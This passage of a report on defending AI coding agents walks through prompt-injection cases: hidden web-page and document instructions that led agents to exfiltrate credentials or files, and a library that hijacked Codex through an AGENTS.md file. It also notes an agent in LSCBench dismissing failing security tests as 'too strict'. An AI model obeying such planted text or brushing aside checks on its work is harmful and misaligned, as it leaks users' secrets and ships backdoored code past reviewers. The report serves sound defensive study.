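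### CaMeL and plans that hostile text cannot change

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates control flow (which steps the agent takes) from data flow (the values that pass between the steps). As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model writes a plan based only on the user's request, and a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. An interpreter then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

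Suppose a developer asks an agent to find the failing test named in issue 212, run it and post the result. The privileged model might write this plan, shown here in simplified form:

```
issue  = read_issue(212)
test   = ask_quarantined_model("Which test fails?", issue)
result = run_test(test)
post_comment(212, result)
```

The plan is complete before either model reads the issue. If the issue contains an instruction to open a file of passwords, the agent doesn't open it, because the plan has no step for that and the quarantined model can't add one.

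The value of `test` comes from the issue, so the attacker can still influence it. The interpreter has recorded where the value came from, so a policy can require it to match the name of an existing test before `run_test` starts. Another policy can stop `post_comment` if the result contains data from a private source and the issue is public. Neither policy requires anyone to recognise the hostile text as an attack.

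*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing about as many tasks as before. The result is strong, but it is weak evidence about programming, which AgentDojo doesn't cover. A request to "fix this bug" is much harder to plan in advance, because the agent has to read the code and run tests before it can identify which files to change. If the privileged model revises its plan after reading untrusted text, the attacker can influence the steps again. If it leaves the work to the quarantined model, the patch is untrusted data, and the interpreter can trace where it came from but can't determine whether it is safe.

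*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises a more technical problem. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and features such as exceptions, which can make a program jump to a different step, make it hard to prove how information will flow. The paper still describes CaMeL as a useful addition to a sandbox. If a sandbox allows email, for example, an injected agent can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check where the contents came from.

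*CARI* (2026), a study of injection in coding-agent workflows, lists several related designs. FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity also label data and enforce rules about where it can go. Progent lets developers program which tool calls an agent may make, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions in separate environments. For a coding agent, such rules are easiest to write for actions with a clear target, such as a branch, a recipient or a file outside the project, and much harder to write for the contents of a patch.

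### What the main products restrict by default

The following defaults come from the companies' documentation between June and October 2026, and they may change quickly:

| Product | Network access | Files and repository | Outside these limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a developer's machine | Sandbox off. Once on, each new domain needs approval | Once on, commands can write to the project and a temporary folder, and read most of the disk | Built-in file and web tools, MCP servers, hooks |
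| Codex on a developer's machine | Off | Can write only to the project and temporary folders | Web search, which uses OpenAI's stored results |
| Codex cloud | On during setup, off while the agent works | Runs in a separate container, without the configured secrets once setup ends | Setup steps |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Limited to GitHub, package registries and similar services | Can push to one branch, cannot merge | MCP servers, setup steps |

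Claude Code has the weakest default of the four, because its sandbox is off until a developer turns it on. Even then, sandboxed commands can read files that hold credentials unless the developer lists those files as protected. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it outside, and in auto mode the action classifier decides whether to allow it. Unless an organisation turns this retry off, a mistake by the classifier can also let a command escape the sandbox.

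OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex cloud can use the network and the project's configured secrets to install dependencies during setup, but removes the secrets before the agent starts. An agent hijacked by untrusted text therefore can't steal those secrets, and it normally has no network access to send anything out. A malicious package could still steal the secrets during setup, without a prompt injection.

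Copilot's cloud agent also limits who can give it text. Only people with write access to the repository can start it, and GitHub says that the agent never receives comments from anyone else. This removes much of the untrusted content, but someone with write access can still assign the agent an issue that a stranger wrote. When the firewall blocks a request, the agent's pull request includes a warning with the blocked address and the command that made the request, which can alert the project to an attack.

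Claude Code and Codex also stop sandboxed commands from changing certain files inside the project, such as the agent's own settings and Git's configuration. Neither tool's list of protected files includes the project's main CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file. In NVIDIA's test, the library took control of Codex by writing an AGENTS.md file, so a sandbox with these rules would not necessarily prevent the same attack.

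### The cost of working inside the limits

Many programming tasks need the network. An agent may discover halfway through a job that it needs another package, current documentation or a test database. If it has no network access, it has to stop or ask for permission.

Some tools fail even when their destination is on the allow-list. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database drivers can't connect because they don't use the proxy, and Docker doesn't work at all. On Linux, developers may have to install extra packages and adjust the system's security settings. On Windows, the sandbox runs only inside WSL2, a Linux environment.

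The usual remedy is to let a particular tool run outside the sandbox, where it has the developer's full access. If the tool takes its instructions from a file in the project, the agent can edit that file and then run the tool with that access, so Anthropic recommends making such exceptions as narrow as possible.

Asking a person about each new domain is more flexible, but it brings back the problem of routine approval, since users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a compromise policy for the company's own staff, which allows expected domains, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval only for unfamiliar ones. An organisation has to know which domains its developers normally use before it can write such a policy.

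### Allow-lists with a way out

An allow-list is only as safe as the services on it. In November 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this on Antigravity, Google's new coding editor. As Willison recounts, a web page disguised as an integration guide contained hidden instructions to collect credentials and code from the developer's project. The agent's browser could visit only listed domains, but the default list included a public service that lets anyone record incoming web requests. The attacker could read whatever the agent sent there.

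A second limit failed in the same demonstration. Antigravity's file tools could not open the file containing the credentials, so the agent read it with a terminal command, which the restriction did not cover. A sandbox that blocked the file for every process would have stopped this step.

Google listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue that it was working to fix. Google could remove the recording service from the list fairly easily, but other cases are harder because the agent may need the service that the attacker uses.

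An agent limited to a few domains can still leak data through one of them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only a few domains, including Anthropic's own API. In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a document with hidden instructions could make the agent upload a confidential file to that API using the attacker's account details. The file ended up in the attacker's account, and nobody had to approve the upload.

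PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and reports that a similar attack worked on the stronger Opus 4.5. PromptArmor gives no success rates and sells a service that monitors AI products for such risks. But the design flaw doesn't depend on how often the model follows injected instructions. Rehberger had already reported the flaw in Claude's chat product, and PromptArmor says Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. After the Cowork demonstration, Anthropic said it was updating the virtual machine, according to Apostol (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

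Checking only the domain name could not have distinguished the attacker's account from the user's. The proxy would have had to inspect the request and accept only the user's own credentials. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, and Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's can make theft possible. GitHub similarly warns that sophisticated attacks may get past Copilot's firewall. In Guan's attacks, the stolen credentials left through GitHub, so no unusual destination was needed.

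Allow-lists are still useful despite these cases. An attacker who could otherwise send data anywhere has to find a suitable service on the list, and a short list gives them fewer options. If an agent needs no network access while it works, an empty list is safest.

### Why harmful code can leave the sandbox

A sandbox limits what a process can do while it runs inside. It has to let the agent write to the project, since that is the agent's job, and it doesn't check the code the agent writes. Once the developer accepts the change, that code runs on other machines, often with access to customer data or production systems that the agent never had.

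The code for the five-minute pause in NVIDIA's test left Codex's isolated environment in an ordinary pull request. An attacker could use the same route to deliver a change that weakens a password check. The agent would need no secrets or network connection to write it, so the sandbox would not normally block it.

The Rule of Two has the same gap. An agent that reads a public issue and proposes a fix for an open-source project takes in untrusted input [A] and can change state [C], but it needs no private data. It therefore satisfies the rule, even though its fix could put a backdoor into software that thousands of people run. Meta acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail, and recommends the rule as a supplement to other security measures.

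The code may also leave the sandbox before anyone merges it. A developer who runs the project's tests in an ordinary terminal gives the agent's code the developer's own access. A CI/CD pipeline can give it the project's credentials. By default, GitHub holds back these automated workflows for Copilot until someone with write access has reviewed the code and approved the run. If that person misses harmful code, it runs with whatever access the pipeline has.

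## The case for treating generated code as an outsider's contribution

Open-source projects have long accepted code from strangers. They keep their secrets out of reach of that code, and someone they trust reviews it before it becomes part of the project. Supporters of a fourth approach want every team to handle an agent's changes this way, even teams that work only on private code, and even when a trusted employee asked for the change.

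### Why a trusted requester is not enough

A change that an employee writes by hand reflects that employee's intentions, but a change written by an agent may also reflect the intentions of anyone whose text the agent read while working. In NVIDIA's test, the developer asked for a new greeting, but a library's author determined what Codex delivered.

The developer often can't rule this out, because they haven't read all the files, error messages and web pages that the agent has. Until someone has checked a change, it is safest to trust it no more than the least trusted text the agent read. Trent takes a similar position on the agent as a whole. He points out that it has the developer's privileges and loads skills, plugins and repository files from outside, and he considers it more accurate to treat the agent as untrusted code that an adversary can steer than as a trusted co-pilot.

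Human programmers also read strangers' text and sometimes copy bad code from it. But a programmer who finds an instruction in a bug report normally knows it didn't come from their employer, whereas a model can mistake it for one that did. The argument therefore weakens as models make this mistake less often. It still has some force even when the mistake is rare, because one accepted backdoor can affect everyone who runs the software, and reviewers can't tell from the request which change contains it.

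### What GitHub enforces for its own agent

GitHub has built much of this idea into Copilot's cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), the company treats Copilot "like an outside contributor in an open source project". The table compares the usual treatment of a stranger's pull request with the defaults that GitHub lists for Copilot:

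| Procedure | Stranger's pull request | Copilot's pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing code | Only to the stranger's own fork | Only to one branch, subject to the project's branch protections |
| Starting the pipeline | May need a maintainer's approval | Needs approval from someone with write access |
| Secrets in the pipeline | Withheld | Possibly available once someone approves the run |
| Required approvals | The author can't approve the change | Neither Copilot nor the person who asked for the change can approve it |
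| Merging | A maintainer decides | A person decides. Copilot can't even mark its draft as ready for review |
| Record of authorship | The stranger's account | Signed commits with Copilot as author and the requester as co-author |

Approval to start a pipeline matters because the pipeline runs the change before anyone merges it. Unlike a stranger's fork, Copilot's branch is inside the repository, so an approved run may have access to tokens and secrets, depending on the project's configuration. A cautious project could test such branches in a job without secrets and reserve them for jobs that run after the merge.

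Waiting for approval also slows down the work, because neither Copilot nor the developer can see whether the tests pass until the run is approved. In March 2026, GitHub added a setting that lets a repository's administrators skip the approval step. GitHub warns in its documentation that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. Skipping approval would matter little for a project whose pipeline has no secrets and can only read the repository, but it would remove an important check from a project that deploys its software from the same pipeline.

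GitHub also doesn't count the requester's approval of a Copilot pull request towards the required number. People can't approve their own pull requests on GitHub, but when Copilot is the author, the employee who gave it the task could otherwise approve the result and get code into the project without any colleague reading it. The rule should also help a little against injection, because the requester may already have read a hijacked agent's misleading account of its work, while a colleague can start with the code. It matters only in repositories that require approvals, since in others the requester can apparently still merge the change alone.

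GitHub extends the rule to automations, which start Copilot on a schedule or in response to an event. The person who created the automation counts as the requester and can't approve its pull requests. By default, automations ignore events from people without write access, so a stranger's issue doesn't start one unless the project opts in.

GitHub can set all of these defaults because it runs both the agent and the repository. Anthropic and OpenAI supply agents, but a repository's host and owners set the rules for merging changes. An agent on a developer's machine also typically commits under the developer's name, so the host can't reliably recognise its work. A team can ask developers to disclose which changes came from an agent, or it can apply the same merge rules to everyone.

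### Sensitive files and small changes

Some files deserve a named owner who has to approve every change to them. GitHub and GitLab both let projects list paths and the people responsible for them. For a project that uses agents, the list should cover at least these files:

- Instruction files, because they steer later agent sessions.
- Build scripts, because they run on developers' machines and in the pipeline.
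- Dependency lists, because one new line can bring in a stranger's package.
- Pipeline definitions, because they determine which jobs receive secrets. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the folder that holds them.
- The list of owners itself, because a change to it could remove the other protections.

An owner's approval comes too late if an agent reviews the pull request first. In the GitInject tests, the reviewing agents loaded instruction files from pull requests before anyone had accepted them. A team can avoid this by having the reviewing agent load its instruction files from the target branch, where an owner has already approved them.

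Projects also prefer small changes from people they don't know. LLVM, a large open-source compiler tools project, advises new contributors to start with small contributions they can fully understand. A team could similarly limit each of an agent's pull requests to one purpose. A new dependency would then stand out in a font fix, whereas reviewers could easily miss it in a rewrite of the whole interface. This limit wouldn't help with a weakness hidden in the code the user requested.

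### A record of how the agent made the change

If a package or web page turns out to be hostile, the project needs to find out which of its changes came from an agent that had read it. Each Copilot commit links to a log of the session that produced it. Copilot also signs its commits, which shows that they came from Copilot and haven't been altered since. But a signature can't show who influenced the agent, because a hijacked Copilot would still sign its commits.

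The Linux kernel tried a much simpler record. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that a policy introduced with Linux 7.0 asked contributors to put an "Assisted-by" tag on patches made with AI help. At first, the tag named both the tool and the model version.

In July 2026, Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, proposed removing these names because he thought they gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* posted a revised version of Brauner's patch and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags. Corbet recalled two reasons for naming the model. The project could identify the commits that might be affected if a copyright ruling went against one model, or if a model proved prone to a particular kind of security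 fault. He didn't know whether the names would ever be useful for either purpose.

Another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to drop the requirement. In a message that Pinchart (2026) quotes, he pointed out that not everyone followed it and that nobody had a clear purpose for the data. By September, the Linux kernel's instructions asked only for the words "Assisted-by: LLM". In October, the maintainers decided to abolish the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites a count in which 1,884 of 18,533 changes, about 10 percent, had the tag. Nobody knows how many of the other changes also involved AI.

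Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, but they now prefer to read this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. This informs the reviewer without leaving a note in each change's permanent description. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a personal blog post, objects that it will be hard to tell whether a model introduced a particular defect.

The tag would have been little help in tracing an injection anyway, because it identified at most a model, and an investigator needs to know what the model had read. It was also easy to get wrong. Konstantin Ryabitsev, another kernel developer, told the mailing list that an AGENTS.md file can easily make an agent add such tags. A hostile AGENTS.md file could presumably cause the agent to omit them.

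The harness could keep a more reliable record by logging the model's name, the user's prompt, and a list of the files, pages and tool results the model received, and by storing the log where the agent can't change it. Such logs can contain private code and access keys, so a team would have to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

### What official guidance and open-source projects require

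Official guidance gives more attention to the agent's inputs and access than to the code it produces. David C's advice for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre covers designing systems around a model that attackers can confuse. Trent describes OWASP's Agentic Skills Top 10, which covers malicious skills, excessive privileges, weak isolation and untrusted external instructions. Both support the premise that a stranger can steer an agent, but neither explains how a project should merge the agent's code.

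Open-source projects have written more specific rules. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* lists the duties of the person who submits a patch, and LLVM has a similar policy. OpenSSL (2026), which maintains a widely used encryption library, and *AI usage*, the policy of Google's Benchmark library, also permit generated code. *LLM POLICY*, from the internet infrastructure software developer NLnet Labs, is much stricter. So is *Project:Council/AI policy*, which the council of the Gentoo Linux distribution adopted in April 2024.

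| Project | Generated code | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed | The submitter reviews all of it and takes "full responsibility for the contribution". Only people can add the sign-off |
| LLVM | Allowed | "There must be a human in the loop". Contributors label substantial generated content |
| OpenSSL | Allowed | For non-trivial use, contributors sign an updated licence agreement and declare the AI use in each commit message |
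| Google Benchmark | Allowed | Contributors disclose all AI use "fully and explicitly". Bots can't contribute on their own |
| NLnet Labs | Banned, except for suggested fixes in bug reports | A human must write all code and documentation |
| Gentoo | Banned | No content made "with the assistance of Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools" |

LLVM also bans agents that act in its online spaces without a person's approval, and names GitHub's @claude agent as an example. Its only exception is a bot that maintains one set of build files. The kernel has a comparable rule that AI assistants looking for bugs "must never send anything" themselves.

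Few of these rules are a response to prompt injection. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that the project received more and more low-quality contributions made with language models during 2025. Stenberg's *AI guidelines* (2025) proposed a policy for curl, a widely used data transfer program, because of the growing number of worthless AI-written vulnerability reports. Gentoo's council cited copyright, ethics and quality. So the policies don't show that projects have found a good defence against hijacked agents. Some could still help, because a contributor who has to read and understand every line might notice what an attacker added.

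A ban on AI-generated contributions is simple, but it may not cover all the code a project distributes. Gentoo's ban applies to contributions to Gentoo itself, and the distribution can still include outside software written with AI. Its users could therefore still run code from a hijacked agent.

### The case for holding the submitter responsible

Linus Torvalds, the creator and lead developer of Linux, opposes bans on AI tools. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports his view that submitters remain responsible for their code, and that how well they understand it matters more than which tools they used. He answered critics by pointing to compilers and text editors, which programmers also use without anyone treating the result as a stranger's work.

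One good practical argument for this view is that someone who must answer for a change has a reason to read it. They could use a separate category for agents' code as an excuse to skip that reading. The rule also works when nobody can tell whether an agent was involved. The kernel's experience with its tag suggests this is common.

Uniform suspicion also has a drawback. Under GitHub's default, a corrected spelling mistake and a rewritten build script need the same approval before the pipeline runs. If nearly every request is harmless, people will get used to approving them, as they have with Claude Code's permission prompts. For developer tools, an article from Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends basing trust on evidence instead of treating it as all or nothing.

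Projects can ask for evidence about code as well. The kernel project expects an AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug to try to reproduce it, test its fix, and state what it could not test. LLVM gives the example of a pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, which it calls a strong signal of correctness. Such evidence helps separate good changes from bad ones, which a label identifying the author can't do. However, a test shows only that the code does what the test checks, and a change that fixes the reported bug can still contain a backdoor.

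Holding submitters responsible for their code protects less against injection than against careless work. If an attacker hijacks a coding agent, even an honest, competent submitter may miss something the attacker designed to escape notice. Blaming the submitter later doesn't protect people who have already run the software.

Torvalds's position also relies on procedures that many companies lack. Linux kernel contributors send their patches to maintainers, who can ask for more tests, review a patch with extra care or reject it. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tells contributors to expect scrutiny "in proportion to how much of it was generated". In a company where employees merge their own work, making the submitter responsible means that only the person who asked the agent for the code checks it.

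A company could compromise by requiring a second reviewer for all code but reserving the slowest procedures for sensitive files. This would be easier to maintain than rules based on who wrote a change. It would still rely heavily on the ordinary reviewer, because a dangerous change can be in an ordinary file. In one GitInject test, the unsafe comparison of secret tokens was in a new module for web forms, which most projects would not have listed as sensitive.

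### Where an agent differs from a stranger

A polished pull request is poor evidence that anyone has checked the code. Maintainers often judge strangers by how much effort they appear to have made, and a clear description and tidy code suggest that someone has thought about the problem. Linebender, a group of open-source graphics projects, warns that language models are good at imitating contributors who have made that effort, so maintainers feel obliged to give more feedback than the submitter's real effort deserves. Linebender also finds that people overestimate how well they understand what an agent has produced.

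Agents also produce far more code. LLVM expects each contribution to be worth more to the project than the time spent reviewing it, and it can turn away a stranger whose work isn't. A company that pays for agents wants them to produce a lot, and its own staff have to check the results. Without more reviewers, the company has to limit how much code its agents submit or accept that each change gets less attention.

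Accountability also differs between agents and human contributors. A stranger who sends good patches for several years can earn a project's trust and has a reputation to lose. An agent's past work is a weaker reason to trust it, because its behaviour depends partly on what it reads in each session. A model that has produced a thousand sound changes could still follow hostile instructions in the next issue it reads. An agent also can't take legal responsibility. The Linux kernel project requires a "Signed-off-by" line in which the submitter certifies their right to contribute the code, and it forbids agents from adding the line because only a human can legally certify this.

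The comparison is least convincing for an agent that runs on a developer's machine. Such an agent may have read private files and run commands before it proposes any code, whereas a stranger who opens a pull request has no access to the maintainers' computers. Thoughtworks notes that a developer's workstation typically holds source code, logged-in sessions, cloud credentials, and connections to the systems that build and deploy software. GitHub's cloud agent works in a temporary environment behind a firewall, but the command-line version works in the developer's current directory and relies on permission prompts.

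Merge rules cover only what the agent submits. In the 0DIN demonstration, the attacker gained control of the developer's machine while Claude Code was setting up the project, before there was any pull request to review.

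## Automated checks on generated code before it is merged

Few reviewers can read every line of an agent's code with equal care, even if they treat it as a stranger's. Automated checks can help, but they have to find two kinds of fault. A model may introduce a vulnerability by mistake, for example by failing to guard against hostile text that visitors type into a form. An attacker may also deliberately get the agent to add harmful behaviour, such as the five-minute pause in NVIDIA's test.

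Most tools look for programming mistakes, because programmers tend to repeat them and the common ones usually have rules already. Behaviour that an attacker invents has no such rule, and the attacker can also run the public tools beforehand and choose something they don't report. If the attacker asks the agent for an ordinary vulnerability, however, a tool that detects that flaw when it is accidental can also detect it when it is deliberate.

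### How often working code is insecure

The 2021 study "Asleep at the Keyboard?" found that about 40 percent of GitHub Copilot's suggestions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable. Copilot only completed code at the time, so the number is now mainly of historical interest. Newer benchmarks give a model a whole programming task, then test whether the resulting code works and whether it withstands attacks. A solution has to pass both sets of tests, because a program that does nothing would pass the security tests.

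*BAXBENCH* (2025) tests how well models write the server side of a web application. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in 14 programming frameworks. The best of the 11 models originally tested produced working, secure code for 35 percent of the tasks. In *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), von Arx, Mündler and colleagues reported a later score of 60 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They left out attacks that exhaust a server's resources, because the tests for these were often unreliable. The same model scored 36 percent on AutoBaxBench, a set of 40 new applications with tests that they had language models write.

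Two other benchmarks use existing software projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) introduces SusVibes, in which agents reimplement 186 features that human programmers had first implemented with a vulnerability. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) introduces LSCBench, which turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages into three tasks, in which the agent fills in a function, writes a whole file or rebuilds a larger part of the project. Both benchmarks' task descriptions cover only what the software should do.

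| Benchmark | Measured by | Model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | von Arx and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 60% |
| AutoBaxBench | von Arx and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 83% | 36% |
| SusVibes | Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| LSCBench | Wu and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25.1% |

None of the 12 combinations of model and harness in SusVibes scored above 12.9 percent for working, secure code. The six agents in LSCBench, which are much newer, scored between 16.4 and 25.1 percent.

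These numbers don't estimate how often an ordinary pull request is vulnerable, because SusVibes and LSCBench consist of tasks that people had already got wrong, and Wu and colleagues favoured the hardest public cases. Some of their agents also appeared to reproduce the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. But security tests can miss vulnerabilities, because they cover only the attacks that someone thought to try. When von Arx and colleagues reran the BaxBench solutions against tests that a language model had written, they found more than twice as many insecure solutions as the experts' tests had.

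The benchmarks show that working code is poor evidence that the code is secure. In one LSCBench task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a Java class that imports archives. It wrote 33 checks, fixed an error they revealed, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four hidden security tests because its code let an uploaded file control which Java classes the program would instantiate. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same library and passed.

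The agents were best at avoiding flaws that a careful programmer would avoid anyway. Across the six agents, 34.3 percent of solutions to memory-safety tasks worked and were secure, compared with 0.7 percent for tasks where the risk was revealing information to the wrong person. Unlike a missing bounds check, which is visible in the code, a rule about who may see a customer's address is usually unwritten.

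Reminding the agent to write secure code helps, but not enough. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code without plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points. In SusVibes, where the agents already had a general reminder, telling Claude 4 Sonnet the exact type of weakness raised its score from 11.8 to 15.1 percent.

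Agents also write vulnerable code more often when similar code in the project is insecure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave five agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the target vulnerability in 91 percent of its attempts when the similar code was secure and 42 percent when it wasn't. The average difference across the agents, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, was 35.4 percentage points. In a separate experiment on web applications, where the agents didn't need to use the neighbouring code, the average difference was 7.8 points.

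Sun and colleagues studied accidental flaws, but they note that an attacker who planted vulnerable examples would exploit the same mechanism. Such an attack would work without an injected instruction, so a detector would have none to find. This risk also gives projects a reason to scan existing code as well as each new change.

### Tracing untrusted data with static analysis

One common method of static analysis follows data from a source, where untrusted text enters the program, to a sink, where using that text could be dangerous. The Python code below contains an SQL injection vulnerability:

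```
name = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The analyser treats `name` as untrusted because it comes from a web request. The second line joins it to a database command, so `query` becomes untrusted as well. The third line runs `query`, and the analyser reports the whole path from the request to the database. The remedy is a parameterised query, which passes the name separately:

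```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

A rule that recognises this safe form stays silent.

The method depends on someone describing the sources, the sinks and the safe forms. The analyser may miss a flaw if a project wraps its database in a custom function that the analyser doesn't understand, and it may raise a false alarm if the project removes dangerous characters in a way it doesn't recognise. Von Arx and colleagues point out that analysers make both kinds of error, and that their accuracy depends heavily on the language and framework.

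Some flaws give static analysis no path to trace because they consist of a missing check. For example, a function that deletes an invoice without checking who asked may contain only correct database calls. Many access-control flaws are missing checks like this one, so static analysis often has trouble detecting some of the same kinds of mistakes that agents make.

An attack test avoids much of the guesswork because it sends hostile input to the running program and checks the result. Von Arx and colleagues audited 71 tests that their system had written for BaxBench and found only one unsound. But among 2,227 working solutions, the system missed 164 vulnerable ones that the experts' tests had caught, mostly because it didn't look for passwords stored as plain text. Each new application also needs its own tests, whereas one static rule can cover thousands of projects.

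### Leaked keys and known malware

Secret scanning searches a change for strings that look like passwords, tokens or access keys. Many providers give their keys a recognisable prefix and length, which makes the search fast and fairly precise. The scan works best before the code leaves the agent's machine, since a key pushed to a public repository is exposed even if nobody merges the change. GitHub's *How we accelerated Secret Protection engineering with Copilot* describes push protection, which blocks commits that contain sensitive data.

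A credential scanner can easily miss an ordinary-looking password, or a key that a hijacked agent has encoded or split into pieces. It may also flag the fake keys that programmers put in tests and documentation. And it checks only what the agent submits, so it can't detect a key that the agent has already sent elsewhere.

Dependency review examines the outside packages that a change adds. GitHub's agent looks up each new dependency in the GitHub Advisory Database, which lists known malware and known vulnerabilities, and considers only vulnerabilities rated high or critical. This is a good defence against packages already reported, but it misses malicious packages too new to be in the database. It also doesn't recheck the project's existing dependencies.

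### Packages that a model invented

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names with malicious code and wait for an agent to install it, an attack known as slopsquatting. In the original study of the problem, 16 models generated 576,000 code samples in 2024. On average, 5.2 percent of the package references from commercial models and 21.7 percent of those from open-source models were invented. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

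Newer models still invent package names, but less often. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five frontier models and found rates between 3.6 and 5.0 percent. All five models invented the same 104 names, which makes those names particularly attractive to an attacker. However, only about 1 percent of the invented names were registered within six months, and publishing the names did not change that rate. At least 23 of the suggested names had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed.

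Checking whether a package exists in the registry does not protect against an attacker who has registered its name, because the package then passes the check. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails even without the check.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) added a second step for package names that pass an existence check. A classifier uses ten features of the name and its registry entry to flag packages that look like poor imitations of well-known projects. They tested the system with 300 prompts on models that run on a developer's own machine. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, so an existence check alone would have let them through. One was `pil`, which resembles the usual name of a popular image library. Many such packages are probably harmless, and a classifier that relies on appearance will miss a malicious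 package with a convincing entry.

A project can avoid most of this uncertainty by keeping a list of approved packages and requiring a named owner to approve any addition. This also covers poisoned rule files that contain instructions to use an attacker's package, where the package name is real rather than a model error. It works less well for projects that add packages every day, because the owner will soon approve them out of habit.

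### Tests that the agent cannot edit

An agent that can edit a project's tests can make almost any change pass, even if it hasn't been hijacked. In LSCBench, when Kimi-K3's own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes decided that "the test is too strict" and left the code unfixed.

LSCBench's grading shows how to prevent an agent from tampering with the checks on its code. The agent works in a container that doesn't hold the final tests. When it stops, the grader copies only the files the agent was allowed to change into a fresh container. A fixed script then rebuilds the project, starts it and runs the hidden tests. The agent can't weaken those tests or alter the script, and a program it left running in the first container has no effect in the second.

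An ordinary project can do much the same without hiding anything. Its CI/CD pipeline can take the tests and build scripts from the target branch, where people have already approved them, and only the new source code from the pull request. Some legitimate changes need new tests, which a person can approve separately so that the agent never rewrites a test and the code under test in a single step.

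A protected test is still unreliable if it checks the wrong thing. Wu and colleagues found that many of the security tests they inherited inspected the source text instead of the program's behaviour, and that an agent could sometimes pass them by adding certain comments. They rewrote the tests, then checked each one by pasting the fix into the vulnerable code as a comment. They accepted a test only if it still failed on that code.

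More often, a project has no test for the harmful behaviour. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a password check for Django, a widely used web framework. The function worked, but it returned too quickly for some accounts, so an attacker could learn which usernames existed by measuring response times. The functional tests checked the function's answers but not its response time.

### Building and running the code in isolation

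Checking a program's behaviour requires running it, which could harm the machine. A project can build and test the change on a temporary machine without credentials, allow only the network connections the build needs, and delete the machine afterwards. During the build and tests, a monitor outside the program's control can record the files it writes, the programs it starts, the addresses it contacts and how long it runs.

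A record of a build's network connections and file writes can reveal harm that source code rules don't cover. In the 0DIN demonstration, a monitor would have recorded an unexpected connection to the attacker, whatever the downloaded commands contained. The project needs a record of normal builds for comparison, because many legitimate builds also download packages and write files.

The monitor records only what happens during the run, and harmful code can be written to activate only on a particular date, for a particular customer or on a particular machine. The library in NVIDIA's test was harmful only in Codex's environment, so a monitor on an ordinary test machine would have recorded nothing unusual. A clean run is therefore weaker evidence that code is safe than a suspicious run is that code is harmful, particularly if the program can detect where it is running.

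### Checks that agents run on their own code

Some coding agents now run several of these checks before they hand over their work. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026), Copilot runs the project's tests and its linter, a program that looks for style problems and simple errors. It also runs CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, along with dependency review, secret scanning and an AI code review. If a check finds a problem, Copilot tries to fix it before asking a person to review its work. In June 2026, GitHub extended the CodeQL, dependency and secret checks to the Claude and Codex agents that work inside GitHub repositories (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

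Teams that build their own agents can add similar checks, for example with CodeShield, the static analysis component of Meta's LlamaFirewall.

GitHub says its checks have prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October 2025. It doesn't say how many changes it checked, how many problems the tools missed or how many warnings were false, so the claim shows only that the checks catch some problems. A team can measure how many flaws the tools miss by adding known flaws to a copy of its project and counting the warnings. It can measure false warnings by running the same tools on changes it already trusts.

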